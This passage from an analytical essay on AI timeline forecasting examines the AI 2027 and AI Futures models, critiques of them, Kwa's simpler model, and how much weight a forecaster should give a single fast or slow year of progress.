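| Horizon needed, according to Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
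| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

Each run also randomly picks a shape for the trend. Lifland gave a 45% chance to a constant doubling time, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the last, and 10% to doublings that each take 10% longer than the last.

With Lifland's central values, the horizon has to grow from 15 minutes to 20,000 working hours, or 16.3 doublings. These take 73 months at a constant pace, 37 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, and 168 months if each is 10% longer (calculated from the inputs, not given in the write-up). The program adds the time for speed and cost, then simulates progress day by day, with AI increasingly speeding up research and shortening the wait. Finally, it subtracts the lead of internal models. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced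 the later model, the central values give September 2028 for a constant doubling time and January 2027 for shrinking ones.

In the code Jurkovic and Lifland published for *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, each run draws its values before the loop that moves time forward, and the loop draws no new ones. A run that draws a slow trend therefore keeps it, apart from the speed-up from AI's help. Lifland's runs had a median of August 2027 and an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039.

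The second method starts when AI matches the best human scores on RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research tasks. It then adds the time AI needs to close several remaining gaps, such as working in large codebases or without feedback. Lifland and Jurkovic sampled the sizes of these gaps with a positive correlation, because whatever makes one gap hard to close probably makes the others hard too. This partly avoids the mistake of sampling stages independently. The method also halves the growth of computing power from 2029 in every run. Because this trend break has a fixed date, the range includes no uncertainty about when it will happen.

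### titotal's criticism

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique of the model. One complaint was that the model left out uncertainty in inputs that strongly affected the answer. Every run started at exactly 15 minutes, although METR had published error bars for that figure, and every accelerating run used exactly 10%. titotal considered the 10% figure one of the most influential in the model and found no good explanation for it.

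Leaving out uncertainty about the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time is more serious than leaving out uncertainty about the starting horizon. If the true starting horizon was half as long, the forecast needs one more doubling, which adds about 4.5 months. Changing the 10% to 5% lengthens the 37-month wait to 51 months, and changing it to 15% shortens the wait to 28 months.

Lifland had by then prepared an updated version, partly in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. It treated the 10% as uncertain, which moved the median by only one month. The number could still matter, because uncertainty in both directions makes some runs faster and others slower, which can widen the range a lot while barely moving the median. Lifland and Jurkovic list the effect of each change on the median but not on the width of the range. The largest effect on the median, 13 months, came from a better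 treatment of diminishing returns to research. Together, the changes moved the median to February 2029 and the late end of the 80% range from 2039 to 2052.

titotal also pointed out a strange property of the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take only

T/(1 − d)

months. For T = 4.5 and d = 0.9 that is 45 months, whether the horizon starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the AI Futures Project replied that anyone who starts from a shorter horizon should also start with a longer doubling time, because how easy a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is. This is a reasonable defence of the curve. It also implies that the starting horizon and the first doubling time are linked, so a program that made both uncertain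 shouldn't draw them independently.

The critique also helped uncover a bug. In the model, AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and, in Lifland's central case, 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder arrived. Halfway between those points, the speed-up should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. Fixing this moved the median by about nine months. The bug affected every run of the simulation, so more runs would not have revealed it.

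Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered his model's probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

The project and titotal still disagree about whether people should base life decisions on such a model. titotal objected because the model has so little empirical support. The project replied that people have to make those decisions anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. The project also moved further from titotal's position on the shape of the trend, saying it should have given acceleration a probability above 45%.

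### The AI Futures Model

The first milestone in the December 2025 model is the automated coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. The model continues to superintelligence, or AI much better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. The median date for the automated coder was late 2030 with Lifland's inputs and 2029 with Kokotajlo's.

The model measures progress in effective compute, the computing power that developers would need to train an equally capable AI with present-day methods. Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so it rises when companies buy more chips or find better algorithms.

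After drawing its inputs, a run converts METR's horizon trend from a function of date to a function of effective compute. It extends that trend to the horizon an automated coder is assumed to need, which gives the effective compute the milestone requires. The program then solves differential equations forward in time. In these equations, human and AI coders use computing power to run experiments, and the experiments improve software. Better software raises effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding. The crossing date is when effective compute reaches the required level.

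The post on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes repeated simulations with different parameter settings and no random events within them. The model's differential equations have a single solution once the inputs are fixed, so all the randomness comes from the initial draw of parameters. In the post, Kokotajlo asks whether forecasters should instead give new paradigms a certain chance each year of changing the slope. That would add trend breaks at random dates, which is closer to how AI research seems to advance, but it wouldn't add yearly noise.

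Some inputs are linked, so runs in which AI quickly gets better at coding also tend to be ones in which it quickly gets better at choosing research directions. Early dates for the automated coder therefore tend to go with a fast rise to superintelligence. An author at the AI Futures Project noted that computing power and staff grow more slowly the further a run goes into the future. This also spreads out the late dates, because a run that misses the years of rapid investment makes the remaining progress more slowly.

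Lifland and Kokotajlo also widened the ranges by hand. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. Kokotajlo moved everything back by a year but added some probability at both ends, including for dramatic progress within the next twelve months. These adjustments may cover some yearly noise, but neither forecaster said how much.

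### How much easier each doubling becomes

The number d has kept its role in the newer model, where it is called the doubling difficulty growth factor. The first doubling of the time horizon needs a certain increase in effective compute, measured in factors of ten. The second needs d times that increase, the third d² times, and so on. The trend is exponential in effective compute if d is 1, faster than exponential if d is below 1, and slower if d is above 1. For n doublings, the total is

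(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

times the increase needed for the first.

Lifland's central estimate was that an automated coder needs a horizon of roughly 125 working years, which is 20 doublings above 15 minutes. Together, those doublings need 20 times the increase that the first one needs if d = 1, but only 10.1 times if d = 0.92, the central estimate. The difference in years can be even larger, because the slower runs continue into the period when investment grows more slowly.

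With the original default settings, changing d from 0.92 to 1 moved the forecast for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. In another test, reported in the discussion below the original post, setting d to 0.99 gave forecasts of January 2040 for an automated coder and March 2044 for superintelligence.

The effect of the curve's shape depends on the other inputs. With Kokotajlo's inputs, replacing the accelerating trend with an exponential one moved the forecast for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. When he also switched to the recent doubling time of about four months, the forecast was 2030. The shape matters less when doublings are quick, so an error in d changes the forecast most in runs with a low slope.

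Little data exists to settle the value of d. One argument for a d below 1 is that horizons must eventually become infinite. Another, from *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, is that longer tasks depend more on general skills such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at these should improve on many long tasks at once. Lifland chose 0.92 partly by guessing, from his own coding experience, how hard successive doublings would be. He did not consider these guesses strong evidence. He also ruled out values such as 0.7 because they fit past progress poorly.

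The main counterargument is that longer tasks have more steps. If an AI has even a small chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each step, it will fail at long enough tasks, and its horizon will stay finite. The project replies that horizons compare AI with people, who also make mistakes on long tasks. It gives the example of human coders running 100 times faster than normal, who could attempt a year-long task many times within the year and so might still succeed more than 80% of the time at any length. This works only if they can tell which attempt succeeded, which may be hard on a long task.

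The jump from 2034 to after 2045 no longer describes the model's default forecast. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) switched the model to METR's revised tasks. An update in August 2026 then made coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, the default way to set the level for an automated coder. The parameter d still matters in the time-horizon version, which remains available and contributes to the combined forecast. The project reduced its dependence on time horizons partly because of disagreement about how fast they will accelerate.

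The change also affects which errors matter most. A simplified version of the new method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the doubling time were seven months, the wait would be 30 months. If the doubling time stayed at five months but today's uplift were only 1.2, the wait would be 33 months. These three waits are calculated from his inputs. Slope error accumulates over far fewer doublings than it did with time horizons, and an error in today's level now matters about as much as slope error. That level is hard to measure because companies mostly estimate uplift by asking their own engineers.

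### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa found the AI Futures Model hard to understand and too sensitive to d, which by his account could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026 he published a replacement with eight parameters instead of 33, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The new model doesn't use time horizons. It forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of the tasks in AI research and development, and the note gives the median as both mid-2032 and late 2032.

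The model has two equations. In the first, S is software efficiency and S′ is how fast it is growing:

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β).

L is human research labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of tasks that AI can do. People work only on the other tasks, so when f reaches 99%, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour as it would without AI. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help. A higher β means that software gets harder to improve as it gets better.

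The second equation sets the share of tasks that AI can do:

f = σ(v[log(CS) − log E]).

Here CS is effective compute, E is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for its success curves, and v sets how quickly greater capability turns into automation.

The program draws each uncertain parameter independently from a triangular distribution, which peaks at one value and falls in straight lines to zero at fixed limits. It then runs the equations forward. β and v each keep their drawn value until the run ends, rather than being redrawn every year. The note plots 40 runs, all of them smooth curves.

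The parameter v shows how much a single draw can matter. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026, and that effective compute was growing 13-fold a year, 2.6-fold from computing power and fivefold from software. If that growth stayed constant and AI began at 37.5%, it would reach 99% in about three years at the fast end of Kwa's range for v and in more than eight years at the slow end. By comparison, one year in which growth was 20% slower on a logarithmic scale would delay the date by about ten weeks. (Both are rough calculations, which leave out the feedback from automation to research.)

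Some inputs are the same in every run. Computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, research staff doubles each year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year, and software efficiency starts with fivefold growth. Because these numbers are fixed, the range of dates doesn't include any error in them, which could be large. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that time horizons grow in proportion to computing power and uses OpenAI's projection of its computing power. A one-month horizon at 80% reliability then arrives seven years later than on METR's trend.

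Kwa wanted to test his model on data from before 2026 but thought this probably wasn't feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025. Without such a test, he had no record of yearly misses to estimate noise from. He has also said that his overall uncertainty is wider than the model's range.

### What happens when every error is shared

Leaving out yearly noise understates a forecast's uncertainty only slightly if the range for the slope is wide, but by a lot if it is narrow. The table below gives the standard deviation of the level, in doublings, for two forecasters who extend an exponential trend. The first uses AI 2027's range for the doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months. The second uses METR's 95% interval for models since 2023, 107 to 161 days, as if it covered all the uncertainty. The table gives each result with and without yearly noise of 0.8 doublings, the lower of the two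 values suggested by other technologies. These standard deviations do not come from the models' write-ups.

| Lead time | Wide slope range, no noise | Wide slope range, with noise | Narrow slope range, no noise | Narrow slope range, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 years | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 years | 7.6 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 10 years | 15.3 | 15.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 |

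Noise widens the first forecaster's range by 13% after one year and by less than 3% after five years. It nearly triples the second forecaster's range after one year and widens it by more than half after five years.

The second forecaster might compensate for the missing noise by widening the slope range until the one-year forecast looks right. The standard deviation after five years would then be about 4.3 doublings, almost twice what it should be. A model with only shared errors can have the right width at one lead time, but it will be too narrow at shorter lead times and too wide at longer ones.

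In Kwa's model, all runs start with the same software growth rate and separate only as their growth rates change. If the error in the growth rate increases a little each year, the error in the level of software efficiency grows roughly with the square of the lead time, so doubling the lead time makes it about four times as large. Short-range forecasts of software efficiency from such a model will therefore look very certain.

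Holding the parameters fixed also makes every path unrealistically regular. In the AI 2027 model, if two runs start together with the same shape and the same boost from AI's help, whichever is ahead after a year stays ahead. METR's series is much less regular. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, its best measured horizon grew at a rate of one doubling every two months. A smooth run could match that jump only with a doubling time below AI 2027's 80% range, and it would then have to keep growing that fast. Some of the jump was probably measurement error, which these models don't simulate either.

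### Whether to add yearly noise

The case for leaving out yearly noise is strongest for distant milestones. At METR's long-run pace of 1.7 doublings a year, yearly noise of 0.8 doublings produces a standard deviation of only 1 to 1.5 years in a crossing date five to ten years away. The slowdown in computing power moves a date by seven years, and plausible changes to d or v move it by five years or more, so a modeller with limited time should work on those first. Another random input would also make the results harder to explain, and AI's short record gives little basis for estimating its size.

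Early noise matters more in a model where better AI speeds up research than in a plain random walk, because a lucky early year also helps every later year. With d at 0.92, one extra doubling at the start removes about a tenth of the effective compute needed for 20 doublings, compared with a twentieth when d is 1. The choice of d still matters much more than early noise.

For a forecast one or two years ahead, yearly noise can be the largest error, especially if the forecaster has used recent data to narrow the slope range. Cotra's horizon forecast for 2026 soon looked too low, which shows how quickly a surprise can come. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she describes another possible surprise. She had predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, and a few months later she thought it had proved her wrong, though on a closer look the case was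 more ambiguous.

Adding yearly noise to a model like AI 2027's would take little work. The program could keep the slope fixed for each run and add a random number to each simulated year's growth. Data from other technologies suggest a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.3 doublings for that number. The modeller would also have to check that the slope range doesn't already include the same noise. AI 2027's range of 2.5 to 9 months drew partly on growth in 2024, which may have been fast by chance. Adding the full yearly noise without reconsidering that range could count some of the same uncertainty twice.

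## How a fast or slow year should move the forecast

If AI progresses faster than forecast in a given year, fewer doublings remain before the milestone, so its expected date moves closer. The forecaster may also have reason to raise the slope for the remaining years, which would move the date closer still. The first effect is simple subtraction, while the size of the second depends on κ.

### Weighing new years against the old estimate

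Suppose a forecaster starts with a slope estimate μ₀ and then observes n years with average growth ḡ. Both μ₀ and ḡ estimate the same true slope. In Alho's terms, μ₀ has variance S²κ, and ḡ equals the true slope plus the average of n independent shocks, which has variance S²(1 − κ)/n.

If both errors follow bell curves, Bayes' rule says to average the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. Multiplying both weights by S²κ(1 − κ) leaves 1 − κ for the old estimate and nκ for the new data, so the new slope estimate is

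μ₀ + w(ḡ − μ₀), where w = nκ/(nκ + 1 − κ).

S cancels, so a volatile trend and a calm one get the same weight if they have the same κ.

After one year, w equals κ. If κ = 0, the forecaster already knows the slope, so a fast year changes only the starting level for the rest of the forecast. If κ = 1, there is no yearly noise, so the forecaster learns the true slope from a single year.

The old estimate counts for as much as (1 − κ)/κ years of new data, which is one year for κ = 0.5 and six years for κ = 1/7. A forecaster who averaged six yearly changes has κ = 1/7, so the seventh year gets the same weight as it would in an average of all seven.

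The surprise, ḡ − μ₀, is measured against the forecast, not the historical average. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt recalled having found the case for very fast progress that year fairly compelling. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. Actual progress was about 50% faster than its historical rate, but still well below what an eight-hour horizon would have required. Someone who had expected that horizon therefore had reason to move the forecast date later, even though the year was faster than usual.

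### One year in the running example

In the running example, the expected rate is 3 doublings a year, with a one-year standard error of 0.9, and the milestone is 15 doublings away. After an average year, 12 doublings would remain and the central forecast of the remaining wait would be four years. The table shows the forecasts after a year that is one standard error faster or slower than average.

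| | κ = 0 | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope after a year with 3.9 doublings | 3.0 | 3.45 | 3.9 |
| Remaining wait (11.1 doublings left) | 3.7 years | 3.2 years | 2.8 years |
| Slope after a year with 2.1 doublings | 3.0 | 2.55 | 2.1 |
| Remaining wait (12.9 doublings left) | 4.3 years | 5.1 years | 6.1 years |

The extra 0.9 doublings bring the date forward by about four months whatever κ is. Any further change comes from the new slope, and for κ = 1 that change is nearly three times as large. A slow year delays the date by more than a fast year brings it forward, for the same reason that slope error stretches the late end of a date range.

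A forecaster can also learn that AI's current level is higher than they thought. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI's time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Its author had expected them to be four times as long, and then raised both the estimated level and the expected pace for the year. Raising the pace is reasonable if the gap opened recently, or if more useful AI speeds up research. But if AI was always that much better at these tasks, its past levels were higher too, and the measured slope should stay the same.

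### How the range narrows

Each new year of data also makes the slope less uncertain. After n years, the share of the next year's error variance that comes from slope error falls to κ/(1 + nκ). If κ is 0.5, that share is one third after one year and one quarter after two. The table shows the running example for κ = 0.5, assuming exactly 3 doublings every year.

| Years observed | Doublings left | Standard deviation of the slope | 80% range for the remaining wait |
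|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0.64 | 3.8 to 7.0 years |
| 1 | 12 | 0.45 | 3.2 to 5.1 years |
| 2 | 9 | 0.37 | 2.4 to 3.8 years |
| 3 | 6 | 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.5 years |

The first year narrows the range from 3.2 years to 1.9. About half of that narrowing comes from knowing the slope better, and the rest from being closer to the milestone. For κ = 0, where there is nothing to learn about the slope, the range narrows only from 1.7 years to 1.5.

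A very slow year can widen the range. If the first year brings only 1.2 doublings, the 80% range for the remaining wait is 4.9 to 9.4 years, wider than at the start even though the slope is less uncertain. A reader asked the AI Futures Project about this when it released its December 2025 model. One of the forecasters replied that another year of data should narrow the range on average, but signs of a longer wait could make them less confident by spreading the probability over more years.

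This arithmetic assumes that the true slope never changes, which gives the sixth year a weight of only one seventh. With the drift of 0.3 doublings used earlier, the newest year's weight settles at about 37%.

### When the evidence is a single new model

Forecasters usually learn about a year's growth from one or two new models, each measured with error. If s² is the variance of a new model's measurement error and the starting level is well known, a one-year surprise has variance S² + s². Only the S² part reflects real growth, so the forecaster should multiply the whole surprise by

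S²/(S² + s²)

before revising either the level or the slope. With S at 0.9 and a measurement error of half a doubling, this factor is about three quarters. A measured 3.9 doublings then counts as 3.69, and for κ = 0.5 the remaining wait is 3.4 years instead of 3.2.

The discount should be much larger when a new model comes soon after the last one, because there has been little time for real growth. Claude Opus 4.6 came only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The running example implies growth of 0.6 doublings in that time, and METR measured about 1.3. But the 95% interval Cotra gives for Opus 4.6's horizon is 3.6 doublings wide, so the standard error is about 0.9 doublings.

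For κ = 0.5, a perfectly measured jump of that size would raise the slope estimate from 3 doublings a year to about 3.6. With the actual measurement error, the same jump would raise the estimate to only 3.06. The right figure is probably between the two, because the error from tasks that both models attempted partly cancels.

Averaging across several new models can reduce their separate measurement errors, but not the yearly noise, which affects all of them. Each new frontier model should also get less weight in the forecast than it would have two years ago, unless the longer tasks from Kinniment and colleagues make the measurements more precise.

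### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The forecasters behind AI 2027 have publicly revised their dates several times and usually explained why. When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, as Kokotajlo later recalled in the AI Futures Project's comments. By the end of the year, both had pushed their dates back.

Much of that change came from the new model. Kokotajlo wrote in December that the model clashed with his intuitions and that he had lengthened his timelines because he thought his intuitions were probably wrong. The trend gave less reason to lengthen them. METR's measure grew faster in 2025 than its long-run average, though AI progress overall was slower than in the scenario.

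One reader took the new forecast to be a four-year delay, from 2027 to 2031. The reader was comparing the scenario's year, which the forecasters had considered the single most likely, with a median. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post to correct such misunderstandings.

The table shows their medians for the automated coder since then.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
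|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | None |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | None |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the April post, said that agentic coding had progressed faster than expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. They gave three reasons: METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend, new models such as Opus 4.6 were still on the fast trend seen since 2024, and they had looked again at the older data.

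Only the second of these is a response to new growth, and it may have been the smallest. METR's change of tasks had already shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 5.4 months to 4.3, and hardly any of that drop came from adding new models. The drop is nearly as large as the forecasters' entire revision.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time, and accounts for that much of his total change of about a year and a half. It revises the milestone itself, which the updating formula doesn't cover.

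In August, Lifland and colleagues described their timelines as slightly shorter, but most of their post is about the method. They introduced forecasts based on coding uplift and on revenue, and simulated the training runs that put software improvements to use. They also made the forecasts explicitly conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, the documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. The April and August dates are therefore not quite comparable.

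Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast uplift grows is a good example of discounting a surprise. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the reported speed-up from AI rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. But the second survey was about Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly because he deferred to colleagues who thought growth was slower. This lowered the rate from 6 doublings per year to 2.4. He chose the figure by judgment, without a formula, but he was right to lower the rate, especially as the two surveys also covered different groups of staff and averaged the answers differently.

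Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. Their agreement is weak evidence about the slope, since an unusually good year for AI would raise time horizons, uplift and revenue together. The AI Futures Project also acknowledged that the forecasters might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Halstead worried that accumulated improvements in pretraining might make 2026 faster than the trend, which would be closer to yearly noise.

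The three August forecasts had 10th percentiles between January and June 2027. Their 90th percentiles were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland.

### The November update

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026 and concerned a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

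The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That is one year of data, so by the formula the share of the increase to carry forward is κ. Before allowing for measurement error, the expected future pace would be 1.9 times the old one for κ = 1, 1.45 times for κ = 0.5 and 1.13 times for κ = 1/7. METR found a lower figure across all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would mean that some of its measured growth was not real.

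One of the project's methods extends the recent pace unchanged, which amounts to setting κ to 1, and dates the superhuman AI researcher to between July and September 2027. Another keeps only the runs of the existing model in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and gives February 2027. Filtering a simulation this way is a legitimate form of Bayesian updating, but these runs contain no yearly noise, so the ones that pass the filter all have parameters that keep them fast afterwards. If the model had yearly noise, some of the surviving runs would be ordinary ones that had one fast year by chance.

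The case for a high κ is that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and AI that helps with research this year will still be available next year. Tadepalli (2026), who had at first largely endorsed METR's findings, disputes this in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments, which a company would naturally expand as its researchers became more productive. In one model, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI.

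Tadepalli also doubts high estimates of how much AI helps researchers. If AI really made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to giving up frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. By this account, much of the fast year came from moving chips to experiments. Such a shift can keep progress at a faster pace but can't keep accelerating it, because the share of chips used for experiments can't grow forever.

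### Whether the revisions overreact to noise

A forecaster who overreacts to noise will tend to reverse themselves, because the next year is usually more ordinary. One who reacts too little will keep revising in the same direction as the evidence builds up. Revisions by a forecaster who weighs evidence correctly should follow no predictable pattern. (This is strictly true of the probability that a milestone arrives by a fixed date, and only roughly true of medians.)

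The AI Futures Project's dates moved later in 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026. That is one reversal in three opportunities. If a coin toss decided the direction of each revision, there would be one reversal or none half the time. Detecting a correlation of −0.5 between successive revisions would take about 30 revisions, or more than seven years at four a year. Detecting a correlation of −0.3 would take about 85, or more than 21 years. Counting each forecaster's revisions separately adds little, because the forecasters use the same data and partly defer to one another.

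A forecaster sometimes has to reverse a revision that was right given what they knew at the time. In the running example with κ = 0.5, a first year of 3.9 doublings moves the expected crossing from 5 years after the start to 4.2. If the second year brings the usual 3 doublings, the best estimate moves back to about 4.5.

Some reversals also have nothing to do with AI progress. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a forecaster placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then rechecked his numbers and found he was close to Lifland. He said his views weren't very stable. This kind of noise makes a series of revisions look like overreaction even if the forecaster gives new data the right weight.

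The size of a revision is no easier to interpret. If Kokotajlo had moved from 5.5 months to 4 purely in response to the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, when the measured horizon doubled in about two months, the updating formula would imply a κ of about 0.6 for him. The same assumption gives about 0.4 for Lifland. If METR's change of tasks instead explains nearly all of the revision, both gave the new growth hardly any weight. (These calculations are not the project's.) The published reasons are consistent with either explanation, and nobody knows the right κ to compare these values with.

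Commentators disagree about the November revisions for similar reasons. Tadepalli thinks people are updating too quickly and finds their updates suspiciously asymmetric. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also worries that some are overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. But he sees many of the revisions as corrections that people should have made months earlier. A single large revision doesn't show whether a forecaster overreacted or corrected late.

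Forecasts made in 2025 suggest that forecasters underreacted to recent data. Todd moved about halfway from the old trend to the new one, which gave the recent data the weight that κ = 0.5 gives to one year, and his forecasts still predicted slower progress than occurred. More weight on the recent data would have done better this time, but one period is only one test of the weight.

Forecasters could make their revisions much easier to judge by changing one thing at a time. If they ran the old model on the new data before changing the model or the milestone, readers could see how far the trend alone had moved the date. If every update also gave the probability of reaching the same milestone by the same date, others could check for reversals.
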